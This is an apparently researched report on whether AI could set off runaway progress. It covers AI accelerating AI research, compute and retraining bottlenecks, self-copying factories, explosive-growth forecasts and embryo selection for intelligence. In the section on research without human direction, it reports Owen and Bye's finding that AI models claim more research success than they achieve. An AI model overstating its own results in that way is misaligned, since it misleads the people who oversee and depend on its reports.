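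Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace of AI progress implies much more than a doubling of research labour. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capability grows with both algorithms and training compute, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share in it. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has grown, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.

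Ideas then run out sooner at the faster pace, while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution must keep rising just to hold progress at the new rate. Cotra's rough figure for today is therefore tenfold, near the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff now report informally. A rise from fourfold to twelvefold in half a year would exceed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% a point if models gained fewer than about seven points in that time, or fewer than about three and a half if labour is only half of research effort.

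But self-reports are poor evidence. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI (interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) found some signs of a speedup in a later round, but considers the data very weak evidence of its size. Lower pay affected which developers and tasks entered the study, and METR could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

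Counting output avoids the problem of self-assessment, but the value of each unit of output may change. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that on standard economic assumptions this makes researchers more than twice as productive, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with him.

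Benchmarks are becoming less informative because models increasingly get near-perfect scores on the ones Anthropic uses. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, in METR's tests of public models, abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Research without human direction

Eth and Davidson's argument requires AI that can replace human researchers, a much stricter requirement than speeding them up. Epoch AI has tested part of it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation that asks a model to discover a new machine-learning technique and compares the result with a recent paper by human researchers that the model has never seen. In this round, the human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

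The best attempts by recent leading models achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". These results are early and rest on a single human method, which is a very small sample. Still, the results are consistent with METR's finding that AI helps Anthropic's researchers a great deal but contributes little of importance on its own.

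In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, says he thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers in at most a couple of years, and possibly in a couple of months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away.

Part of his evidence is how fast the companies have adopted their own tools. Over the summer of 2026, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used coding agents most increased their spending on them from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day. By August, Claude "led" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research work, up from under 1% in February. The OpenAI figure measures only spending, and a sevenfold increase may buy much less than seven times the help.

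Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2024 the best models could barely solve a problem from a high-school competition, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He points out that it did so without the ability to ask deep questions or open new fields. Mathematicians value those abilities because they want to understand their subject, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or the model smarter. A machine that relies on persistence and wide reading should therefore achieve more in AI research than in mathematics.

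His example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Many researchers had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, helped networks handle long sequences. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

The analogy is weakest where checking an answer is expensive. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, but the only sure way to learn whether a new design works in a very large model is to train one. Epoch's task seems to be the kind Patel has in mind, with a measurable goal and a solution that people had recently found, but the models fell far short. However, a test of AI's mathematical ability in 2024 would have been equally discouraging.

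### What could stall the loop

Even if the loop passes the threshold, the gains may stay confined to tasks that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that the rest of the economy pays for. The loop needs only the narrow ability, so AI could become ever faster at optimising code and training recipes while improving slowly in fields without automatic scoring, perhaps for lack of data. METR measured its doubling on well-specified tasks and is unsure how far it carries over to messier work.

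Cunningham and colleagues answer their own objection by suggesting that a narrow system might discover something broad, such as a method that learns from far fewer examples or keeps learning after release. There are also signs that AI's research judgement is improving. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with Claude's at the same points in a project. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

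A speedup may also fade as the gains from improving one component near their limit. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost to 55%, so efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total to 50.5%, which adds only 9% more efficiency. Even eliminating the cost of that process would only double the original efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI should help most where results are easy to check, as with making a finished model run faster, and least with new architectures.

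Improvements in data may reach the same limit once developers have cleaned up their training material, though AI could help design the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. The counterargument is that developers shift their effort to whichever component becomes the bottleneck, because improving it is then most valuable, and the loop resumes if AI can help there. The 700-fold fall in the time needed to match GPT-2 suggests that software as a whole has had plenty of room for improvement.

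Retraining sets a different limit. A new generation of models takes months to train, and improved algorithms don't produce a better AI researcher until that training is done. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also shorten training. If efficiency doubles, a three-month run takes six weeks, but only for the same model. A developer who uses the gain to train faster cannot also use it to train a more capable model, so rounds can keep getting shorter only if efficiency improves enough to do both. This makes the near-zero round times of a true singularity unlikely, but it is a much smaller obstacle to achieving several years' worth of progress in one year.

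The hardest objection to answer is that computing power for experiments is scarce. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models. If AI supplied a hundred times the research labour on the same chips, discovery would be ten times faster under Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. But if every idea needs an experiment of a fixed size, the extra labour would add almost nothing once the chips are busy. Researchers have tried to work out which assumption is closer to the truth from changes in the price of labour relative to computing power, but the results were inconclusive.

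Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This argument holds only if small experiments are a good guide to large models. Evidence suggests they often are not, because algorithmic progress has been faster at the largest scale than at small scale. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, an algorithm helps only when there is enough computing power to exploit it, so with a fixed stock of chips, capability stops rising however good the algorithms become. But they also suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected ever more chips, and would have reason to look for other kinds if the supply were fixed.

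*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. Companies are also buying more chips with the money that better models earn and attract. This can keep progress accelerating even if software alone could not, but progress then also depends on chip factories, power supplies and data centres, which take far longer to build than a program takes to copy. These facilities also need permission, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

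## Could robots and self-copying factories make the whole economy accelerate?

Chip factories, power plants and data centres are slow to build partly because people have to build them. If robots did that work, while other robots mined the metal and assembled more robots, the physical economy would have its own feedback loop, with machines producing more machines. The idea goes back at least to the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself from a store of parts. A NASA summer study, published in 1982 as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, sketched a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and use local rock and sunlight to build a second factory like itself in about a year.

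### Growth from copying

The speed of such a loop depends on its copying time, which is how long a stock of equipment takes to produce a second stock like itself. If that takes two years, the stock grows by about 41% a year (a factor of √2).

| Copying time | Growth per year | Stock after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7% | 4 times |
| 5 years | 15% | 16 times |
| 2 years | 41% | 1,024 times |
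| 1 year | 100% | about a million times |

These figures are upper limits because they assume that machines never wear out and make only more machines. If equipment that could copy itself in two years spends three quarters of its time making cars and kitchens for people, copying takes eight years and growth drops to 9% a year.

Any slow step lengthens the copying time. Suppose the two years consist of eighteen months of mining, machining and assembly, followed by six months of chip making. If robots did everything except the chip making ten times faster, the copying time would fall to 7.8 months, which is growth of about 190% a year. Even infinitely fast robots couldn't cut it below six months unless chip making also sped up.

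A part that the loop can't make at all is a worse problem than one it makes slowly. NASA's designers wanted the lunar factory to make nearly all of its own parts, but expected to ship in some difficult ones, such as electronics. If the supply of these imported parts grows by 3% a year, the factory can't grow faster than that for long, even if they are only 1% of its weight. Chips are the obvious worry on Earth too, because a chip plant relies on thousands of suppliers and some of the most precise machines in existence.

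If the copying time stays constant, growth is only exponential. Going from today's few per cent a year to 41% would be an enormous acceleration, but it would happen only once. Continuing to shorten the copying time requires better designs, which come from research.

Self-copying factories also couldn't keep multiplying for long on one planet. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If industry doubled its energy use every two years from today's total, it would need all of that sunlight within about 25 years. Environmental damage would start well before then. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) warn in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. They don't expect efficiency gains to prevent this, because people tend to use the savings to produce and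 consume more.

### The industrial explosion

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a sequence that begins with AI that can replace human researchers, which would bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Some of that progress would be in robotics. Once AI and dextrous robots could replace almost all skilled labour, the material economy could extract its own materials, assemble its own robots and build the factories, power plants and chips for the next round of production. They call this an industrial explosion.

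According to this argument, existing machines haven't made the whole economy accelerate because they have always needed people to work alongside them. A workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists gains little from another hundred lathes. If robots can do the machinists' work, the workshop can add operators along with the lathes, and returns no longer have to fall as the number of machines grows.

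The simplest model of this is the AK model, in which output is a fixed multiple, A, of the stock of capital, K. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, a sceptical essay, traces two well-known projections of explosive growth to it. The growth rate in the model is:

share of output reinvested × A − share of capital that wears out each year

In a rich country, capital is worth very roughly three years of output, so A is about a third. If people reinvest a quarter of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth is 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 3%. Even this is an overestimate for machines alone, since workers produce much of today's output. So removing the need for workers keeps growth from fading but doesn't make it explosive. If capital cost only one year's output and people reinvested 40% of output, growth would be 35%. An industrial explosion therefore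 needs machines that are very cheap relative to what they produce, and in MacAskill and Moorhouse's account, the earlier burst of research supplies them.

That earlier step has a wide margin on MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimates. Using Jones's model, they calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the decade's end. Even on their conservative assumptions, they expect AI's research effort to grow ten-million-fold in the ten years after it matches that of humans. Research also needs laboratories and physical work, which they give a weight of 30%. If those didn't grow at all, the thinking would have to grow about 43% faster to compensate, which is well within their estimate.

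A footnote credited to the economist Philip Trammell raises a more damaging objection. Suppose researchers run out of tasks they can do in parallel, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds the same fixed amount to the pace of progress. The ten-million-fold increase then raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. That is just enough to fit a century of progress into a decade, but according to the footnote, this is no longer clear if ideas also get harder to find. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the same objection to standard growth models, which assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Its author still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but doesn't base this on the usual evidence.

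MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person, though improving rapidly. According to the commentator Kristjan Port, as summarised in Daily Baltic's *Robots could build the factories that sideline human workers* (2026), robots are still held back by the unpredictability of the physical world and a lack of data on physical tasks to learn from. Companies can collect more data by having workers wear cameras, but language models had most of the internet to start from. There is also little sign of a general industrial build-up. Singhal, Kortis and Mischke report in *Why America's AI Boom Isn't an Industrial Boom* (2026) that the AI boom has yet to reshape investment across the wider industrial economy.

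### Who pays for the next round?

Robots that can build factories still need someone to pay for the land, the ore and the first set of machines. AI research also needs someone to pay for chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues include this need for investment in their model of automated research, and it changes the threshold for an explosion.

Davidson and colleagues treat the economy as a network of sectors in which better technology in one makes research in the others more productive, as with chips and software. They call this a technological feedback loop. There is also an economic feedback loop, in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

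Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research labour available, but the next doubling takes 2.2 times the effort. With software alone, each doubling then takes longer than the last. If the better software also earns enough to buy chips and staff that add 15% to research effort, the total becomes 2.3 times as large (2 × 1.15), which exceeds the 2.2 needed, and progress accelerates. This model includes money in the loop, whereas the question of whether software alone could run away treated it as an outside input.

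In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors is enough for growth to become infinite within six years.

Automation could also run short of funding. Workers earn most of the income in today's economies, and their savings pay for part of the machinery that replaces them. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could continue without those savings. Suppose output is 100. Workers earn 60 and save a tenth of it, or 6, while the owners of machines earn 40 and save 30%, or 12. If the next stage of automation costs 15, the owners' savings can't cover it alone, and driving wages down too quickly would leave too little to fund it. Once the owners earn 55, they save 16.5 and no longer need the workers' savings.

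Edhan and Hellman call that point "breakaway". Breakaway lasts only if each step in automation brings in enough extra savings to cover its extra cost. A step that lowers total output can still help if it shifts enough income from workers to machine owners.

### Molecular manufacturing

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed an extreme version of the self-copying factory, one too small to see. His "assemblers" would be machines the size of large molecules that build objects almost atom by atom, by holding reactive chemicals in exact positions. They could also build more assemblers. In his example, an assembler copies itself in a thousand seconds, so after ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion of them.

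He expected such speed because small machines have less distance to cover. If an arm a metre long swings back and forth once a second, an arm 100 nanometres long whose tip moves at the same speed does so ten million times a second. A factory made of such parts could therefore process its own weight in material quickly. In *Nanosystems* (1992), a much more technical book, Drexler estimated that a one-kilogram system could make about a kilogram of products an hour.

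Self-copying is essential to the scheme because a single assembler would be too slow. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley pointed out in Scientific American in 2001 that an assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to place one mole of atoms, which is 12 grams of carbon. He also argued that assemblers were impossible. A chemical reaction depends on all the atoms around the site, so a machine would need many "fingers" to control them, and the fingers would not all fit (he called this the fat fingers problem). He added that the atoms would stick to the fingers and could not be released.

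Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that build proteins) assemble molecules precisely without them, he said, and an assembler would likewise bring whole reactive groups together and let them react. The two men debated this in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003. Smalley objected that enzymes need water, and that the water-based chemistry of living things can't make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his factories would work without a solvent, using conveyors and mechanical positioning instead of molecules that drift together.

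Drexler was right about the fingers, since living cells already do what Smalley's argument ruled out. But ribosomes are weak evidence that diamond can be built in a vacuum, so Smalley's challenge still stands on that point. *A Matter of Size*, a 2006 review by the US National Research Council, concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, and recommended experiments.

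Experimenters have built pieces of the idea. In 2003, shortly before the exchange, a group in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back, by mechanical force alone. In 2011 researchers at New York University copied a pattern of DNA tiles through two generations, though they had to supply the new tiles and change the temperature themselves. In 2013 a group in Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a thread and joins the amino acids it meets in order. Each link takes hours, while a bacterial ribosome makes more than ten a second. None of these is an assembler, and none helps to make the next one. A bacterium can copy itself in as little as twenty minutes, but only within the chemistry that Smalley described.

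### From 4% to 100% a year

Even with ordinary robots, some forecasters expect faster growth than any large economy has ever had. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several examples. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that growth of 30% a year or more was possible within a decade. Sholto Douglas, now at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, advice that Elon Musk endorsed.

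Moll and Imas are economists who expect AI's abilities to keep exploding. They nevertheless consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. They suggest starting from how rich one expects people to be and working back to the growth rate, because growth rates mislead intuition:

| Growth per year | Whose figure | Times as rich after 15 years |
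|---|---|---|
| 2% | roughly the recent US rate | 1.3 |
| 4–5% | Moll and Imas | 1.8–2.1 |
| 10–15% | Amodei | 4–8 |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 51 |
| 100% | Douglas | 32,768 |

They accept that nothing in growth theory forbids the lower rows, and say that an undergraduate textbook model with innocuous-looking numbers can produce them. But they argue that five assumptions must all hold:

- automation spreads fast through the whole economy;
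- people go on spending heavily on the things that machines make, instead of on personal services or scarce materials;
- someone can afford the output, and firms invest to produce it;
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value;
- automated research makes technology itself grow explosively.

Listing conditions makes any forecast look improbable, but these conditions don't fail independently. If AI automated research, automation would probably spread faster everywhere else. Growth may not need the last condition, because factories that copied themselves quickly enough would grow at double-digit rates without new technology. The second condition is the hardest to get around because it depends on what people want rather than on what machines can do.

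By contrast, simulations in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* suggest that growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating closer to 50–70% of them. These results surprised the modellers themselves. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a supporter of the explosive growth view argues from a partial precedent, that economies have often grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. This shows how fast people can build factories, but those countries could copy technology that already existed.

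The smallest forecasts come from a different calculation, which multiplies the share of tasks AI affects by the saving on each. Daron Acemoglu used it in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to estimate how much AI would add to productivity. Price of Thinking's *Productivity growth* explains his figures: about 20% of American work tasks are exposed to AI, firms could profitably automate only about 23% of those soon, and the average cost saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over a whole decade.

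The same formula can give very different answers. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it in the same year and got a central estimate of about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expected about 1.5 points a year for ten years, according to Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025).

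All of these calculations treat AI as a tool of fixed ability that firms gradually adopt. They include no feedback, so they could not produce an explosion whatever the inputs. According to O'Neill and colleagues, high and low forecasts differ mostly because AI researchers assume that machines will match people at almost everything, while most economists don't, and the low estimates consider only recent models such as GPT-4. Acemoglu's figure may be a fair estimate of what the AI of 2024 could do by 2034, but it is poor evidence about AI that designs factories.

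A common mistake in the opposite direction is to treat growth in AI use as growth in economic value. In 2026 Cathie Wood, head of the investment firm ARK Invest, predicted double-digit US growth because the amount of text that AI models process had risen 25-fold in a year. Official figures published that day put growth at an annualised 1.5%. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *AI正在重写经济增长* (2026), replies that use is not the same as value, and points to the optical fibre that companies laid in the dot-com boom, much of which sat idle for years. It also reports that ARK itself assumes productivity growth of 5–7% and workforce growth of 1%, which together imply economic growth of 6–8%, below double digits.

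Moll and MacAskill have since bet on the question, on terms reported in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill and two others win if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and a partner, so they would profit on average if the chance of winning is better than one in five. The size of the stakes suggests sincere disagreement, but MacAskill's side could accept those odds without thinking that explosive growth is likely by then.

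### Fast machines and slow GDP

Both sides could be right about the technology and still disagree about gross domestic product (GDP), because GDP weights each kind of output by what people spend on it. Say half of spending goes on factory goods and half on personal services. If robots raise the output of goods by 40% a year and services grow by 2%, GDP at first grows by 21%. But if the prices of goods fall faster than the quantities people buy rise, goods' share of spending shrinks. When it has fallen to 10%, GDP growth is 5.8%, and at 2% it is 2.8%, even though factory output is still growing by 40% a year. This is the weak-links argument applied to what people buy, and the economist William Nordhaus has used similar reasoning to build tests for an approaching singularity.

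AI already looks a little like this. Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) quotes estimates by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that US output of AI, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. In dollar terms, the whole sector came to about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the US economy. The newsletter Import AI quotes Korinek and McKelvey as calling the growth "largely invisible in conventional GDP statistics".

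Part of that is a measurement problem. When subscribers get a much better model for the same monthly fee, GDP doesn't rise unless statisticians adjust for the improvement. But part of it is real, because a firm's AI purchases add to final output only if they help it sell more or better goods. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America puts the effect on the economy so far at 0.1% and expects the eventual productivity boom to be perhaps ten times larger.

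An industrial explosion would be easier to detect than improvements in software, because new factories and robots count as investment, which is part of GDP. If a country doubled its stock of machines every two years while they were still expensive, the growth would appear in its statistics almost immediately. It would be missing from the statistics only if the price of machines fell about as fast as their number rose, and by then there would be enough robots to observe the growth directly.

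## Could genetic engineering of intelligence speed up progress?

People could try to have children who are better at research, instead of building machines to do it. Good's fallback was selective breeding, and modern genetics offers similar but faster methods. Geneticists would learn which DNA variants are associated with higher intelligence, and parents would use that knowledge to have more intelligent children. Some of those children would become researchers, a few would work on genetics, and their discoveries would help the next generation of parents.

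"Intelligence" here mostly means what IQ tests measure. Testers scale the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15, which puts about two people in three between 85 and 115. Genes account for very roughly half of the differences in IQ between people. Thousands of common genetic variants contribute, each only slightly, and a polygenic score predicts a person's IQ by adding up their effects.

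### Choosing among embryos

The simplest method, embryo selection, is already on sale. It adds a step to in vitro fertilisation (IVF):

1. Doctors collect eggs and fertilise them in a dish, which produces several embryos.
2. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo and reads the DNA.
3. A company calculates a polygenic score for each embryo.
4. Doctors transfer the embryo with the highest score. If it fails to implant, they try the next one.

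The average gain, compared with picking an embryo at random, is:

gain in IQ points = expected best of n embryos × within-family spread × accuracy of the score × 15

If you draw ten values at random from a bell curve, the highest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the first term. The second term is there because siblings differ less than strangers do. The genetic variance among siblings is about half that of the population, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the spread within a family is √½, or 0.71, of the spread in the population. Accuracy is the number of standard deviations by which intelligence rises when the score rises by one standard deviation, and the best recent estimate is about 0.45. The final 15 converts the answer into IQ points.

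For ten embryos the gain is therefore 1.54 × 0.71 × 0.45 × 15, or about 7 points.

A gain of 7 IQ points would be hard to notice in one child, but across a whole population it would make very high IQs much more common. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If everyone gained 7 points and the spread stayed the same, 1 in 177 would, about four times as many. The number of people above 160 would increase more than sixfold. If exceptional people make a large share of discoveries, even a method that raises IQ only slightly could affect science.

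But the fourfold increase requires every family to use IVF. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, Gwern doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever do so. If 10% did, the number of people with IQs above 145 would rise by about a third.

### How accurate are the scores?

The figure of 0.45 comes from a study published in April 2026, in which a company's researchers tested their own polygenic score on siblings. Siblings are the right comparison because embryos from one couple are siblings too. A score that only picked up family background, such as the parents' income, might distinguish between strangers but not between siblings.

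The researchers used two groups of European ancestry. UK Biobank, a health database of British adults, supplied 4,642 pairs of siblings who had taken a 13-question reasoning test. The ABCD Study, which follows American children, supplied 736 pairs aged nine or ten who had taken a longer set of tests. In both groups, a sibling whose score was one standard deviation higher than the other's did about 0.36 standard deviations better on the tests.

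The rest of the 0.45 comes from a correction for noise. A test that takes a few minutes measures ability imprecisely, and random error weakens any correlation. The British test has a reliability of 0.607, meaning that about 61% of the variance in its results reflects lasting differences. Dividing the measured effect of 0.355 by the square root of 0.607 gives 0.456. The same correction gives 0.41 for the American children, and the precision-weighted average of the two is 0.45. The method is standard, and parents presumably care more about a child's ability than about one test result, but about a fifth of the 7 points depends on this correction.

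Outsiders can't fully check the result. All three reviewers at first asked for the complete algorithm, which the researchers withheld because it is part of a commercial product. One reviewer then strongly recommended rejecting the paper. The journal published it with an editor's note that nobody can independently verify how much of the variance the score predicts. The researchers also ran their checks on a second score, built from public data. The results support their general conclusions about siblings but can't confirm the accuracy of the commercial score.

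The score also works less well for people of non-European ancestry, because researchers built it from the DNA of people of European descent. Among the American children, it kept 89% of its effect in Hispanic children, 66% in African Americans and 59% in East Asian Americans, though the last figure comes from only 136 children. At 59%, the 7 points would shrink to about 4.

Most of the disagreement about embryo selection comes down to the accuracy term. The formula roughly reproduces several published estimates for ten embryos:

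| Estimate | Accuracy | Gain (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gusev, with an earlier score | 0.22 | 3.5 |
| April 2026 study, before correction for noise | 0.36 | 6 |
| Gusev, upper limit | 0.37 | 6 |
| April 2026 study, after correction | 0.45 | 7 |
| Gwern, upper limit | 0.57 | 9 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | 0.71 | 11.5 |

The largest of these comes from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, reports that they assumed a spread of 7.5 points among siblings and that the embryo selected really was the best. In the formula's terms, their score captures half of all the variance in IQ, far more than any existing score does.

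The best-known low estimate comes from *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), in which Karavani, Zuk and colleagues put the average gain at about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. They also tested height predictions on 28 large families with grown children. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest predicted height was the tallest in only seven families, and in five that child was shorter than the family average. So the average gain may be real even though the result for any one couple depends largely on chance. The average matters more for a forecast of national research output, because chance differences cancel out over millions of births.

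### Gusev's objections

The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev makes a broader case against the method in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He takes his upper limit from a large study of siblings, which found that common variants explain 14% of the variance in measured IQ within families. More data would bring scores closer to that limit but couldn't take them past it. The April 2026 score explains about 13% before correction for noisy tests, which is consistent with his limit. That correction accounts for almost all of the difference between his 6 points and the newer 7. He also points out that a person's measured IQ differs by an average of 8 points between two tests taken a month apart.

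He also objects that selection could have side effects. Genetic variants associated with higher IQ also tend to be associated with autism and anorexia. He calculates that selecting for years of education could raise the risk of bipolar disorder about 1.4-fold. The April 2026 study looked for such effects in 20 psychological traits and found mostly the opposite. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, and no more autistic traits than other children. But the study compared children from different families, so family background may explain part of this result.

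Gusev also doubts that geneticists understand what the scores measure. In one analysis of UK Biobank, variants that raised IQ in children who inherited them tended to go with lower IQ in children whose parents carried them but didn't pass them on. He suspects hidden biases in the data. Testing a score on siblings removes most of that problem from the estimate of its accuracy, but doesn't show what would happen over several generations of selection.

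The most important objection for progress is that a higher IQ may not cause all the outcomes correlated with it. In the April 2026 study, a sibling whose genetic score was one standard deviation higher had only 0.154 standard deviations more education. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by 1.09 standard deviations, which would raise intelligence by about half a standard deviation but education by only a sixth. Nobody has measured the effect on scientific discoveries. The economist Robin Hanson has more general doubts about enhancing human intelligence.

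### Why more embryos add little

Couples could try to make up for a weak score by choosing from more embryos, but the returns fall quickly. At an accuracy of 0.45:

| Embryos | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best (standard deviations) | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Gain (IQ points) | 2.7 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 15.5 |

The eleventh embryo has a 1 in 11 chance of being the best so far, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance. When a later embryo is the best so far, it usually beats the previous best by a smaller margin, because values at the high end of a bell curve are bunched together. Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain from picking the best one.

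Ten embryos is an optimistic assumption, since Gwern puts the typical number at about five. Some of those have abnormal chromosomes, some don't survive freezing, and others fail to implant or miscarry, so couples often end up with their second or third choice. Gwern modelled these losses for two groups of real IVF patients, using the best genetic score available in 2016. The losses reduced the expected gain from about 3 points to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. If the same proportion of the gain remained today, 7 points would become 1 or 2. Young, fertile couples would do better, but most don't need IVF.

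### Many generations in a dish

The stronger methods start by removing the limit on the number of eggs. If biologists could turn a person's skin or blood cells into stem cells, and then into eggs, a couple could have hundreds of embryos to choose from. According to the table, choosing from that many would add 12 to 15 points.

A much bigger gain would come from breeding the embryos with one another, which Shulman and Bostrom call iterated embryo selection. Their 2014 paper describes four steps:

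1. Read the DNA of a set of embryos and pick the best.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, which would take six months or less.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes have added up.

No child is born until the last round. If every round gave the same 7 points, ten rounds would add 70 points in about five years, whereas ordinary breeding would take more than two centuries. The real total would be lower, because each round uses up some of the variation that the next one needs. The score would also become less reliable, because many of its variants have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with ones that do, and repeated mixing separates them. Breeding from a few donors also causes inbreeding, so the programme would need either many donors or to use some of its selection to remove harmful variants.

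Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects over the next 50 years, but that adding eggs and sperm made from stem cells could allow "very large changes". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, reprints their paper's abstract in its announcement, *New Paper*.

A strong method could matter even if few people used it. If 1% of children gained 60 IQ points and everyone else gained nothing, about 84% of that group would have an IQ above 145, and the total number of people above that level would rise sevenfold. That is a larger increase than if every family in the country chose the best of ten embryos.

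Nobody can do iterated selection yet. Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but the human version is harder. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have predicted the first human birth from such cells in about 2033. Iterated selection would need the process to work many times in a row without damaging the cells. Gwern guessed that a programme might cost between $1 million and $100 million, which would be easier to justify if many families used the resulting embryos. Many parents would object to raising children who were only distantly related to them, as these children would be.

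### Editing many variants at once

Editing could introduce the wanted variants directly, whereas selection can only choose among those the parents have. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated that ten edits could cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2% and that of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%. They didn't model intelligence, but they think editing could one day produce large changes in it. They expect that editing tens or hundreds of variants may become possible in about 30 years.

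The results for disease don't carry over easily to intelligence. Heart disease and diabetes have a few rare variants that protect strongly, so a handful of edits achieves most of the reduction in risk. But a typical variant shifts a trait by less than about 1% of a standard deviation, which for IQ is 0.15 points. Gaining 15 points would take at least 100 such edits, all of them correct.

The edits probably wouldn't all be correct, because geneticists mostly know which stretch of DNA is associated with a trait, but not which letter in it causes the effect. Visscher and colleagues calculate that if two of ten edited variants do nothing, the effect on a trait such as blood pressure falls by a fifth. An edit to the wrong letter could also affect some other trait.

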